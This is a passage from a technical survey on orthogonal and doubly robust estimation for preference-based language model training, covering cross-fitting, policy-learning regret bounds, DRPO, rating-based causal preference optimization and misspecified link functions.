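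In one simulation, Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated a treatment's effect using a random forest, a flexible prediction method, to account for background variables. Plugging in the forest's predictions gave estimates that clustered well above the true effect. They then used a second forest to predict who received the treatment, and estimated the effect using only the part of the treatment that this forest couldn't predict. On the same data, these orthogonal estimates centred on the true effect.

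Orthogonality limits the effect of small errors in the nuisance estimates, whereas double robustness allows one estimate to be badly wrong as long as the other is right. A smooth doubly robust score is also orthogonal, but an orthogonal score may not be doubly robust. For example, *Orthogonal machine learning for conditional odds and risk ratios* (Ge and Díaz, 2026) constructs orthogonal losses for the ratio of two success rates and for its logarithm. Because these quantities are nonlinear, the squared error in the predicted success rates still affects the result even when the treatment probabilities are exactly right.

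Suppose a treatment works for 20% of patients and the first stage estimates 25%. On the log scale, the plug-in error is 0.22, and the orthogonal correction reduces it to 0.02. If the first stage estimates 40%, the plug-in error is 0.69, and the correction reduces it only to 0.19. A doubly robust correction would remove the error completely in both cases.

### Cross-fitting and the rate condition

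The correction depends on the reward model's residuals, which are misleadingly small on the model's own training data. If the model has memorized its labels, those residuals are zero. The correction is then also zero, which leaves the developer with the plug-in estimate, even though the reward model may be badly wrong about new responses.

Cross-fitting avoids correcting a reward model with the same labels it was trained on. The developer splits the labelled data into, say, five parts, fits the reward model and the reference probabilities on four of them, and computes the residuals on the fifth. The developer repeats this with each part held out and averages the five results, so every label contributes to the final estimate. Training a single reward model and setting aside some labels for the correction takes less compute but leaves fewer labels for each stage.

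Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which even slight overfitting causes harm. They add a tiny share of each record's own noise to the first-stage estimate, and with $n$ records this share shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The estimate is excellent by the usual standards, but without sample splitting, the resulting bias grows without limit relative to the sampling noise of the final estimate. Cross-fitting removes this bias.

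Narita and colleagues used cross-fitting to estimate the value of a policy from the records of CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company. CyberAgent had randomly assigned one of several algorithms to choose the design of each advertisement, so they could predict one algorithm's click rate from another's records and check the prediction against the actual rate. Their estimator had a smaller mean squared error than importance weighting or a standard doubly robust estimate, whether or not they knew the algorithm's probabilities of choosing each design.

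Even with cross-fitting, the product of the two errors has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, because sampling noise in the final estimate shrinks at that rate and an ordinary confidence interval allows for that noise but not for bias. The product shrinks fast enough if each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Roughly, with 10,000 labels each error must be well below 0.1 for their product to be well below 0.01. The plug-in estimate would need the reward error alone to be well below 0.01. The weaker requirement of orthogonal estimation matters because, as *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* notes, statisticians have only coarse guarantees about how fast many machine learning methods converge.

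An accurate estimate of one quantity can also make up for a less accurate estimate of the other. If the reward error shrinks only as $n^{-0.15}$, the condition still holds when the error in the reference probabilities shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$. In the best case, the developer generated the labelled responses and recorded their probabilities, so the reference probabilities are known exactly. The product of the two errors is then zero for any fixed reward model, even a poor one, and a better reward model only reduces the noise.

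### From evaluating a policy to choosing one

Choosing a policy is harder than evaluating a fixed one because an optimizer compares many policies and tends to pick one whose estimated value is too high. The estimates must therefore be accurate for all the policies at once.

Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, solve this problem for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to offer someone job training. For each person $i$ with characteristics $X_i$, treatment $W_i$ (1 or 0) and outcome $Y_i$, they compute a doubly robust estimate of the benefit of treatment:

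$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i) + h_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_{W_i}(X_i)\big).$$

Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. If $\hat e_i$ is the estimated probability that person $i$ receives treatment, the weight $h_i$ is $1/\hat e_i$ for a treated person and $-1/(1-\hat e_i)$ for an untreated one. As before, the formula adds a weighted residual to a prediction. Among the policies the decision maker allows, they then choose the one that maximizes the average of $(2\pi(X_i)-1)\,\hat\Gamma_i$. This amounts to training a classifier to predict whether each score is positive, with scores farther from zero counting for more.

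Athey and Wager prove that the regret of this policy is at most of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}/n}$. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the policy class as the largest number of people whom the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. The proof requires cross-fitting, nuisance errors that meet the product condition, and a VC dimension that grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. It also requires overlap, meaning that everyone had at least some minimum chance of being treated and of not being treated. Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov had earlier achieved the same rate with importance weighting when the treatment probabilities were known. With estimated probabilities, their bound generally shrinks more slowly.

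*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) adds that the constant in Athey and Wager's bound depends on the lowest possible variance in estimating the value of the best policy in the class. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) extends the approach to more than two actions, but still far fewer than the number of texts a language model can choose from.

### When nuisance errors have second-order or fourth-order effects

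In *Orthogonal Statistical Learning*, Foster and Syrgkanis (2019) give a general result for two-stage problems, including policy learning and treatment effect estimation. Let $L(\theta,g)$ be the expected loss of a policy or other target $\theta$ when the nuisance is $g$. They use half the data to estimate the true nuisance $g_0$ by $\hat g$, with error $\varepsilon$, and the other half to choose $\hat\theta$ by minimizing the loss with $\hat g$ plugged in. The excess risk, which for a policy is its regret, is $L(\hat\theta,g_0)-L(\theta^*,g_0)$, where $\theta^*$ is the best choice under the true nuisance.

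Their stronger theorem has four assumptions:

- At $\theta^*$ and $g_0$, a small nuisance error doesn't change the slope of the loss in any direction: $D_g D_\theta L(\theta^*,g_0)[\theta-\theta^*,\,g-g_0]=0$. This is Neyman orthogonality for a loss.
- No small step from $\theta^*$ towards another member of the class lowers the loss to first order.
- The loss is strongly convex in the predictions of $\theta$, which means that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount $\lambda$. An allowance for nuisance error relaxes this slightly.
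- The loss is smooth, so that its curvature and its higher-order response to nuisance errors are bounded.

Under these assumptions, with high probability,

$$L(\hat\theta,g_0) - L(\theta^*,g_0) \;\le\; C_1 R_n + C_2\,\varepsilon^4,$$

where $R_n$ is a bound on the second stage's own error when it treats $\hat g$ as correct. The constant $C_2$ can grow as fast as $1/\lambda^2$, so the guarantee weakens as the loss gets flatter. The class doesn't have to contain the true optimum, and it can be a class of neural networks.

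Many policy-learning objectives have no curvature, because a policy's value is a plain average of rewards. For these objectives, Foster and Syrgkanis prove a bound of $R_n + C_3\varepsilon^2$, which requires orthogonality at every policy in the class instead of only at the best one. The doubly robust value estimate meets this requirement because its bias is a product of errors for any policy.

Liu, Cinelli and Harchaoui (2022) prove in *Orthogonal Statistical Learning with Self-Concordant Loss* that, for losses that curve near their optimum, the nuisance error has at most a fourth-order effect with orthogonality and at most a second-order effect without it. The effect can be first-order for an objective that is neither curved nor orthogonal. For example, if the estimated value of every policy is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the chosen policy can be up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best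 one.

| Second-stage objective | Without orthogonality | With orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| Curved near its optimum | $\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon^4$ |
| No curvature | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^2$ |

The powers in the top row are twice those in the bottom row because orthogonality reduces how much a nuisance error tilts the objective. The tilt moves the optimum by a proportional amount, and near a curved optimum the loss is proportional to the square of the distance from it. Orthogonality reduces the tilt from order $\varepsilon$ to order $\varepsilon^2$, so the loss falls from order $\varepsilon^2$ to order $\varepsilon^4$.

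The KL penalty gives the RLHF objective this kind of curvature, which is why the plug-in loss of about $\operatorname{Var}(d)/2\beta$ is already second-order. If the developer trains on the corrected value instead, and has enough labels to ignore sampling noise, the effective reward error for each response becomes

$$d\,\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big),$$

and this takes the place of $d$ in the variance formula. When both errors shrink together, the loss is fourth-order.

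If the third response's reference probability in the three-response example is again estimated as 0.40, the correction reduces the effective error on that response from 1.5 to 0.25. If the KL penalty still uses the true reference policy, training on the corrected value with $\beta=0.5$ gives a policy with a true value of 0.74, compared with 0.79 for the ideal policy and 0.26 for plug-in training. The loss on the penalized objective falls from 0.50 to 0.008. A real developer would do less well, because the correction gets noisier as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

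### Correcting the remaining product

The product of the two errors is sometimes too large to ignore. In *The Statistical Cost of Second-Order Orthogonality*, Escanciano and Terschuur (2026) estimated a treatment effect in simulations where the nuisance functions were hard to learn. Excluding one stress test, the 95% confidence intervals from ordinary orthogonal methods contained the true effect only 32% to 80% of the time.

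The product of the two errors does the most damage when both errors follow the same pattern. For instance, a reward model might overrate long answers while the estimated reference probabilities overstate how common long answers are. The product is then positive for many long answers, so these values don't cancel when averaged.

Both errors can be detected from the data. In the three-response example, the weights should make the labelled data match the policy, which gives the third response 71% of the time. With the reference probability misestimated as 0.40, the weighted share is only 59%. Labels on that response are 1.5 points below the prediction. Multiplying the 0.12 shortfall in weighted share by this 1.5-point gap gives 0.18, exactly the remaining bias. Subtracting it brings the estimate back to 0.26.

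*Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML* (Chernozhukov and Shi, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. The method measures the weighting error on one data record and the prediction error on a different one, then averages over all such pairs of records. Using the same record for both would multiply its noise by itself and create a new bias.

With many background variables, the analyst also has to decide which error patterns to look for. *Higher-Order Debiased Estimators for General Treatment Models* (2026) removes the part of the bias captured by a list of $k$ functions. Chernozhukov and Shi instead train a model to predict the first-stage residuals and use its output as a single pattern. They prove that their correction gives exactly the same answer as updating the outcome prediction with residuals from the other records and then computing the ordinary orthogonal estimate.

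The correction removes only the bias that lies along the chosen patterns. If the analyst knows only the overall size of each error, the worst-case bias is as large as it was without the correction, because all of the error could lie outside those patterns. The correction can also make an estimate worse. Chernozhukov and Shi give an example in which two biases cancel, so removing one leaves the other.

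Correcting more patterns removes more bias but adds variance. In a standard model of a treatment effect with background variables, Escanciano and Terschuur show that correcting $k$ patterns adds variance of order $k/n^2$. When the background variables are continuous, removing the bias in every direction would make the variance infinite. They therefore limit the added variance and use the data to choose the correction that captures the most error within that limit. In their simulations, again leaving aside the stress test, this raised the coverage of the 95% intervals to between 94% and 97%.

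How much any method can improve on the product depends on what the analyst knows. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models* (2026) describes a setting in which the analyst has black-box nuisance estimates and bounds on their errors, but doesn't know whether the true functions are smooth or simple. A developer with a neural reward model is in a similar position. *It's Hard to Be Normal* (Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that in this setting, no method can beat the ordinary orthogonal estimate's rate for a standard treatment-effect model if the unexplained part of the treatment follows a normal distribution. If the unexplained part is not normal and is independent of the background variables, the paper shows that an estimate can do better by using the shape of the distribution. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness*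 (Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) explains that higher-order corrections can improve on the ordinary estimate when analysts know something about the nuisance functions, such as how smooth they are.

The gains also depend heavily on the quality of the first stage. Chernozhukov and Shi estimated how eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan affects American households' financial assets. When the first stage used linear models, a random-forest correction raised the estimate by \$1,849. When the first stage already used random forests, the same kind of correction changed the estimate by only \$54. In simulations with a known treatment effect, a random-forest correction reduced the typical error by 38–43% after linear models and by less than 2% after gradient boosting, a stronger prediction method. When the first stage is strong, Chernozhukov and Shi suggest using the correction mainly to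 check for errors that the two nuisance estimates share.

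## Does a doubly robust correction work when the first stage is a preference model?

The correction described so far needs labels that rate one response at a time. In RLHF, labellers usually compare two responses, and a comparison doesn't give a residual for either response alone. The first doubly robust method for training language models avoided this problem by using ratings. A later one, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), extended the correction to pairs.

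### Training on ratings

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, trained language models on texts that each came with a number, such as a star rating or an upvote count. Such data are much more common than comparisons; at the time, Hugging Face hosted thousands of datasets of this kind and fewer than 50 with paired responses.

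Learning from readers' ratings is a causal problem because readers usually choose what they read. People who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and also more likely to rate them highly, so a language model trained on those ratings could learn to write hateful text. The developer needs the average rating $\bar r(y)$ that a text $y$ would get if everyone read it. The value of a language model $\pi$ is then $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\bar r(y)]$.

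Random assignment makes this quantity measurable. If a crowdsourcing site gives each reader a text drawn from a distribution $q$, the reader's tastes can't influence which text they see. Lin and colleagues then write the value in two ways:

$$V_{\text{IW}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,r\right], \qquad V_{\text{DR}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,\big(r-\hat r(y)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big].$$

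Here $r$ is the observed rating and $\hat r$ is a model that predicts ratings. Training on the first formula is called causal preference optimization, and training on the second is its doubly robust version. The second formula has the same form as the correction for a reward model, with $q$ in place of the reference policy. To avoid generating new texts throughout training, a batch is drawn once from a fixed language model and reweighted as $\pi$ changes.

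Lin and colleagues also assume that one reader's rating doesn't depend on what other readers saw, and that the language model writes only texts that had some chance of reaching a reader. The second assumption is hard to meet. If each reader gets one text at random from a corpus of 1,000, each of those texts has probability 1/1,000 and every other text has probability zero, but a language model mostly writes new texts. Lin and colleagues expect this to cause little trouble because they first fine-tune the language model on similar text. In their experiments, they also replaced the exact assignment probabilities with estimates from a language model fine-tuned on the dataset, and found that this worked better. The estimates give new texts some probability, but the weights are then only estimates too, so an inaccurate rating model can bias the result again.

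The experiments used Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. One dataset held comments from Reddit and Gab that annotators had marked as hateful or not. The other came from an experiment in which people read short texts about the Hong Kong democracy protests and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. On the comments, the doubly robust method beat both ordinary fine-tuning and training on the rating model alone. It also did better than importance weighting alone, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

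On the Hong Kong texts, importance weighting alone did better than the doubly robust method. The ratings were hard to predict, and the rating model was a linear regression on word categories, so it may have added more noise than it removed. The judgments were also noisy, with human annotators agreeing with one another only a little more often than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and with GPT-4 about as often.

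In the toughest test, Lin and colleagues trained a rating model on the Hong Kong ratings with their signs reversed. Training a policy on this model alone gave a significantly worse result than training on the original rating model. The doubly robust method, which still used the correct ratings for its correction, gave a somewhat better policy than it had with the original rating model. The theory predicts the lack of harm but not the improvement. A reversed rating model predicts roughly the negative of each rating, so the residuals are about twice the ratings themselves instead of ordinary prediction errors. This should add a lot of noise, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why the policy improved.

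### Estimating how often a policy wins

Lin and colleagues suggested extending their method to comparisons, and in 2025 Xu and colleagues published DRPO, which does this. Let $g^*(x,y,y')$ be the probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$ as a response to $x$. DRPO's target is the probability that the policy's response beats the reference policy's:

$$p^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g^*(x,y,y')\big].$$

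The reference policy scores 50% against itself. The target makes sense even if no reward function explains people's choices, so it doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

When Bradley-Terry holds and the developer allows every possible policy, the policy that always gives the best response maximizes both the win probability and the true reward. With a restricted set of policies, different policies can maximize the two. Suppose there are three prompts, and one policy improves on the reference answer to one of them by 6 points, while another improves on the answers to the other two by 2 points each. The first policy gains more total reward (6 points versus 4) but wins 67% of comparisons, while the second wins 75%.

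Each record in the data holds a prompt, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the reference policy, and a label $z$, which is 1 if the labeller preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The direct estimate uses a fitted preference model $\hat g$ to predict how often the policy's responses would beat the two recorded ones:

$$\hat p_{\text{direct}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_1) + \hat g(x,y,y_2)\big].$$

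A Bradley-Terry reward model can supply these predictions, with $\hat g(x,y,y') = \sigma(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y'))$. The direct estimate is a plug-in method, so it inherits the preference model's errors.

The importance-weighted estimate needs no preference model. With $\hat w = \pi/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it averages half the weight of whichever response won:

$$\hat p_{\text{IW}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat w(x,y_1)\,z + \hat w(x,y_2)\,(1-z)\big].$$

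The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct one and corrects it with the labels:

$$\hat p_{\text{DR}} = \hat p_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\big(\hat w(x,y_1)-\hat w(x,y_2)\big)\big(z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big)\big].$$

With a preference model, the residual is the label minus the predicted probability. If the policy gives $y_1$ more weight than $y_2$ and $y_1$ loses more often than the preference model predicts, the correction lowers the estimated win rate. If both responses have the same weight, their comparison adds nothing to the correction.

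The difference between the weights appears because Xu and colleagues use every record twice, once as $y_1$ against $y_2$ with label $z$ and once as $y_2$ against $y_1$ with label $1-z$. If the preference model is accurate, this at least halves the variance of the correction compared with using each record once. They prove that in large samples no regular estimator has a lower mean squared error than theirs if both nuisance estimates converge to the truth and meet the product condition.

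The three-response example shows how the estimates differ even with unlimited labels. The policy trained with $\beta=0.5$ gives the overrated third response 71% of the time. If Bradley-Terry holds, this policy beats the reference policy only 48.3% of the time, so training made it slightly worse. The wrong reference probabilities in the table are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, instead of a third each.

| Estimated win rate (true value 48.3%) | Only the reward model is wrong | Only the reference probabilities are wrong | Both are wrong |
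|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60.6% | 48.3% | 60.6% |
| Importance-weighted | 48.3% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| Doubly robust | 48.3% | 48.3% | 51.3% |

When both inputs are wrong, the doubly robust estimate removes about three quarters of the direct estimate's error. It still falls on the wrong side of 50% and is no more accurate than importance weighting alone.

### Training on the corrected estimate

DRPO chooses the policy that maximizes $\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The first part of $\hat p_{\text{DR}}$ averages over the policy's own responses, so the developer has to generate new ones as the policy changes during training. For each labelled pair, Xu and colleagues draw three responses $y^*$ from the current policy in their summarization experiment and two in their dialogue experiment. The preference model predicts how often each would beat a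 recorded response.

Apart from constant factors and the KL penalty, each training step then increases

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat g(x,y^*,y_2)\,\log\pi(y^*\mid x) \;+\; \operatorname{clip}\big(\hat w(x,y_1)\big)\,\big(z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big)\,\log\pi(y_1\mid x)\Big],$$

where the average runs over both orders of every pair, and the algorithm treats everything except the two logarithms as fixed numbers. The first term encourages new responses that the preference model expects to win. The second changes the probability of recorded responses according to how far the labels differ from the predictions. If $y_1$ wins when the preference model gave it a 90% chance, the residual is only 0.1. If the model gave it a 30% chance, the residual is 0.7, and training raises the probability of $y_1$ much more strongly.

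Clipping limits the weight of a single record. Xu and colleagues report a clipping range of 0.04 to 2.5, which reduces noise but brings back some of the bias that the full weights would remove. If the algorithm differentiated the clipped weight directly, a record outside the range would have no effect on training. Treating the weight as a constant and differentiating the logarithm lets that record keep a limited effect. Xu and colleagues also estimate the KL penalty with a low-variance formula from GRPO and set $\beta$ to 0.04.

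The formula for $\hat p_{\text{DR}}$ assumes that $\hat g(x,y,y')$ and $\hat g(x,y',y)$ add up to 1. A Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this, but a language model judge may not, because it may favour whichever response comes first. If training uses both orders of each pair, with a separate prediction for each, the correction removes this error too, provided that the weights are correct and unclipped.

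The theory assumes that the developer fitted the preference model on separate data or used cross-fitting. The training algorithm takes a finished preference model as input, so the developer has to do either one before running it.

### What the regret bounds compare

Xu and colleagues derive upper bounds on the regret of PPO-type methods, DPO-type methods and DRPO when the Bradley-Terry model holds. In the table below, $n$ is the number of labelled pairs, $v$ measures the flexibility of the policy class, like the VC dimension, and $c$ is a positive constant. $e_r$ is the root mean squared reward error, and $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the root mean squared relative error in the reference probabilities.

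| Method | Upper bound on regret, up to constants |
|---|---|
| PPO-type | $\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + v/n + e_r$ |
| DPO-type | $e^{-c/\beta} + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{v/n} + e_{\text{ref}}$ |
| DRPO | $\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + v/n + e_r\,e_{\text{ref}}$ |

If both errors are 0.2, the last term of the bound is 0.2 for PPO and DPO and 0.04 for DRPO, before constants. When the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, a bound like DRPO's still holds for the win probability, with the preference model's error in place of $e_r$.

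The bounds in the table are on regret in true reward. A correction helps PPO less on the penalized objective with a fixed $\beta$, because PPO's loss there is already second-order.

Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that DRPO gives a better policy than PPO or DPO, because a method's actual regret can be far below its bound. For example, if the reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, $e_r$ rises but the policy doesn't change.

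DPO's bound can be just as loose. Suppose a developer in the three-response example has unlimited comparisons but runs DPO with incorrect reference probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. If the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses, DPO still recovers the true reward differences. With $\beta=0.5$, its policy has a true value of 0.76, compared with 0.79 under the correct reference probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, both policies have true values above 0.99. The last term of the bound is about 0.15 for both values of $\beta$.

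The comparison also depends on $W$, the largest importance weight that any policy in the class can have. In the proofs, PPO's bound multiplies the reward error by $\sqrt W$, while DRPO's bound multiplies the product of errors by $W$. Setting other constants aside, DRPO's term is smaller only if $e_{\text{ref}}$ is below $1/\sqrt W$. If weights can reach 100, the reference probabilities must be accurate to within about 10%. DRPO's bound also multiplies the sampling term $\sqrt{v/n}$ by roughly $W$, and PPO's doesn't, because DRPO's correction depends on a limited number of labels, while PPO can score as many new responses as the developer can generate.

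The proof for DPO assumes that the reference policy gives every possible response at least some minimum probability, and the bound grows in inverse proportion to that minimum. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token texts, so at least one of them must have a probability of about $10^{-47}$ or less. This makes the bound far too large to be informative for a real language model.

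### When the developer knows the reference probabilities

A doctor decides on a treatment partly from things that never appear in the patient's record. Outside randomized trials, analysts therefore have to estimate the probability of each treatment, and they can't be sure that the estimate is right. A language model, by contrast, computes a probability for each token as it writes. Multiplying these gives the exact probability of the whole response:

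$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) = \prod_t \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A developer who generated the labelled responses can store this number with each response, or recompute it from a saved copy of the model.

The stored probabilities must match the way the developer sampled the responses. Lowering the sampling temperature, for instance, makes likely tokens more likely, so the model's unadjusted probabilities would give the wrong weights. Some sampling methods exclude unlikely tokens, so responses that contain those tokens never appear in the data, and no weighting can correct the preference model's errors on them.

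If the developer knows the reference policy's exact probabilities, the last term disappears from both DRPO's bound and DPO's. If Bradley-Terry also holds, the bounds give little reason to prefer DRPO to DPO. DRPO's advantage in this setting is that it doesn't need Bradley-Terry to hold.

Variance remains the main problem. In the three-response example with 100 labelled pairs, the importance-weighted win rate has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. The doubly robust estimate reduces this to 3.4 points with the faulty reward model and 2.9 points with a perfect one. Even a perfect preference model helps only modestly because it can't predict how an individual labeller will choose between two similar responses. As with ratings, the noise grows as the policy moves away from the data.

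Public datasets usually don't come with exact probabilities. When they don't, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the recorded responses. They did this for their dialogue experiment, using both the chosen and the rejected responses. Errors in this estimate multiply across tokens. If the estimated model makes each token 1% too likely, it makes a 100-token response 2.7 times too likely.

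### Testing double robustness on film reviews

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on a fixed policy. They fine-tuned a small language model on IMDb film reviews and used it as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier labelled the more positive response in each pair of its responses as preferred. They trained a second policy on these labels with DPO. Its true win rate against the reference policy, computed by simulation, was 0.681.

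They then estimated this win rate with four versions of the doubly robust estimator, one for each combination of a right or wrong preference model and right or wrong reference probabilities. The wrong preference model gave random numbers between 0 and 1. The wrong reference probabilities came from the language model before fine-tuning. They averaged the squared error over 500 simulations at each sample size.

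With both inputs wrong, the error was much larger than with either one right, and it barely fell beyond 800 labelled pairs. With both right, it was close to zero at 1,500 pairs. This is good evidence that the estimator behaves as the theory predicts. But the experiment covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy, and its inputs are either correct or badly wrong. A developer is more likely to have two moderately wrong inputs, where the size of the product of their errors matters.

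### Win rates after training

For summarization, Xu and colleagues used the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts, with a reference model that other developers had trained on a filtered part of the data, so the reference probabilities were wrong for the full dataset. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset and trained policies based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both experiments.

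Experiments with DRPO used two preference models: the Bradley-Terry reward model that PPO used, and a general preference model. The general model compares two responses without giving each a single score, so it can represent cyclic preferences. On TL;DR, both versions of DRPO beat PPO and DPO by a wide margin. On HH, the version with the general preference model did best, while the Bradley-Terry version did about as well as DPO and won 57% of comparisons with PPO.

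The 57% is the most informative result, because both methods used the same reward model. It suggests that DRPO makes better use of an imperfect reward model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. DRPO also replaces an unbounded reward with a win probability, which can't exceed 1. In the three-response example, this change alone turns a 1.5-point overestimate of the third response's reward into a 0.22 overestimate of its win probability. The experiments compared DRPO with nine other methods, but not with a version of DRPO that lacked the correction term, which would have separated the two effects.

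PPO was also difficult to train on HH. When the reward model was trained too long and became overconfident, PPO tended to collapse into repeating high-scoring tokens. Xu and colleagues therefore used a reward model from the first pass through the data, with 72.1% accuracy, and searched for settings that kept PPO stable. This makes the comparison fairer, but a 57% win rate against such an unstable method is still modest.

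They also compared DRPO with seven variants of DPO, using TL;DR again and AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judged the models they had trained on HH. Xu, Ye and colleagues list the results in a set of slides, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, adjusted for response length.

| Method | DRPO's win rate against it on TL;DR | Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
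|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 92.2% |
| rDPO | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| DRPO | – | 86.4% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| RSO | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| ORPO | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| CPO | 90.0% | 73.6% |

CPO here means contrastive preference optimization and is unrelated to Lin and colleagues' method. DRPO beat all seven variants on TL;DR but came third on AlpacaEval, well behind Dr. DPO. Ordinary DPO scored 83.9%, only 2.5 points less than DRPO. Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO are designed for datasets with mislabelled pairs, and earlier research had found signs of such errors in HH. Xu and colleagues expect DRPO to improve with a preference model that also accounts for labelling errors.

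DRPO's 98.5% win rate over IPO is suspiciously high. IPO also maximizes the probability of beating the reference policy, so with unlimited data and correct reference probabilities it should find the same policy as DRPO. Wrong reference probabilities could explain part of the gap, but so could poorly chosen IPO settings.

The TL;DR win rates are also imprecise. All seven are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be if each came from 200 comparisons. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate against ORPO would run from about 51% to 64%. With 200 comparisons on HH, the interval for the 57% win rate against PPO would run from about 50% to 64%.

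All the win rates measure a language model's preferences, which may differ from those of the people who labelled the data. For summaries, GPT-4o-mini was instructed to prefer the shorter one if it was clear and kept the main idea. A method that learned to write shorter summaries would score better, even if the original labellers cared less about length. But the rankings held at lower sampling temperatures, where DPO improved and PPO got worse.

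### The same correction in treatment policies

Research on treatment decisions provides more direct evidence for this kind of correction. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) studies how to choose treatments when a preference function defines which results are better. It starts with a plug-in policy and adds a one-step correction based on the efficient influence function, from which DRPO's estimator is also derived. The correction consistently improved the policy in its experiments. However, these policies choose among a few treatments, so the importance weights are much easier to control than in a language model.

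DRPO can still work with a wrong Bradley-Terry model, but only if the reference probabilities are accurate. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) instead trains the policy without assuming a particular link function.

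## Can orthogonal methods protect against a wrong model of human choice?

The link function, which turns reward differences into choice probabilities, is also a nuisance. A developer who uses the Bradley-Terry model assumes that this function is the logistic curve instead of estimating it.

A wrong curve distorts the fitted rewards even with unlimited labels. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0. In each comparison, the labeller's personal taste adds 1.5 points to one of the two responses at random, and the labeller then chooses according to a steep logistic curve. For a true gap of $u$, the link function is

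$$\Phi(u) = \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-1.5)\big) + \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+1.5)\big).$$

This curve is almost flat for small gaps and rises steeply around a gap of 1.5. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a Bradley-Terry model fits it as follows:

| Comparison | True gap | True preference | Fitted gap | Fitted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 56% | 0.34 | 58% |
| B over C | 2 | 94% | 3.31 | 96% |
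| A over C | 3 | 99.9% | 3.65 | 97% |

The fitted rewards rank the responses correctly but make the gap between B and C almost ten times the gap between A and B, when it is really twice as large. If the reference policy gives the three responses equally often, the ideal policy with $\beta = 1$ gives A 71% of the time. A policy that uses the fitted rewards and moves equally far from the reference policy gives A only 59% of the time. Its true value is 2.58, compared with 2.64 for the ideal policy and 1.67 for the reference policy, so using the wrong curve loses about 6% of the possible improvement.

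### Treating the link as unknown

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, by Nathan Kallus of Netflix and Cornell University, lets the link function be any increasing curve. Instead of penalizing KL divergence, it maximizes reward while keeping the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy within a limit $\kappa$. The best policy $\pi^*$ still has the familiar closed form, with $\beta^*$ set so that the average KL divergence equals $\kappa$.

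For any policy $\pi_\theta$ and any labelled pair, define the index

$$t_\theta(x,y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

As in DPO, the closed form makes the true reward gap equal to $\beta^*$ times the best policy's index $t^*$, so

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi(\beta^* t^*) = \Psi(t^*).$$

Econometricians call this a single-index model because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through one number. If the developer's policy class contains $\pi^*$, a condition called realizability, some policy in the class explains the labels through some increasing curve $\Psi$. DPO looks for the same policy but sets $\Psi$ to the logistic curve.

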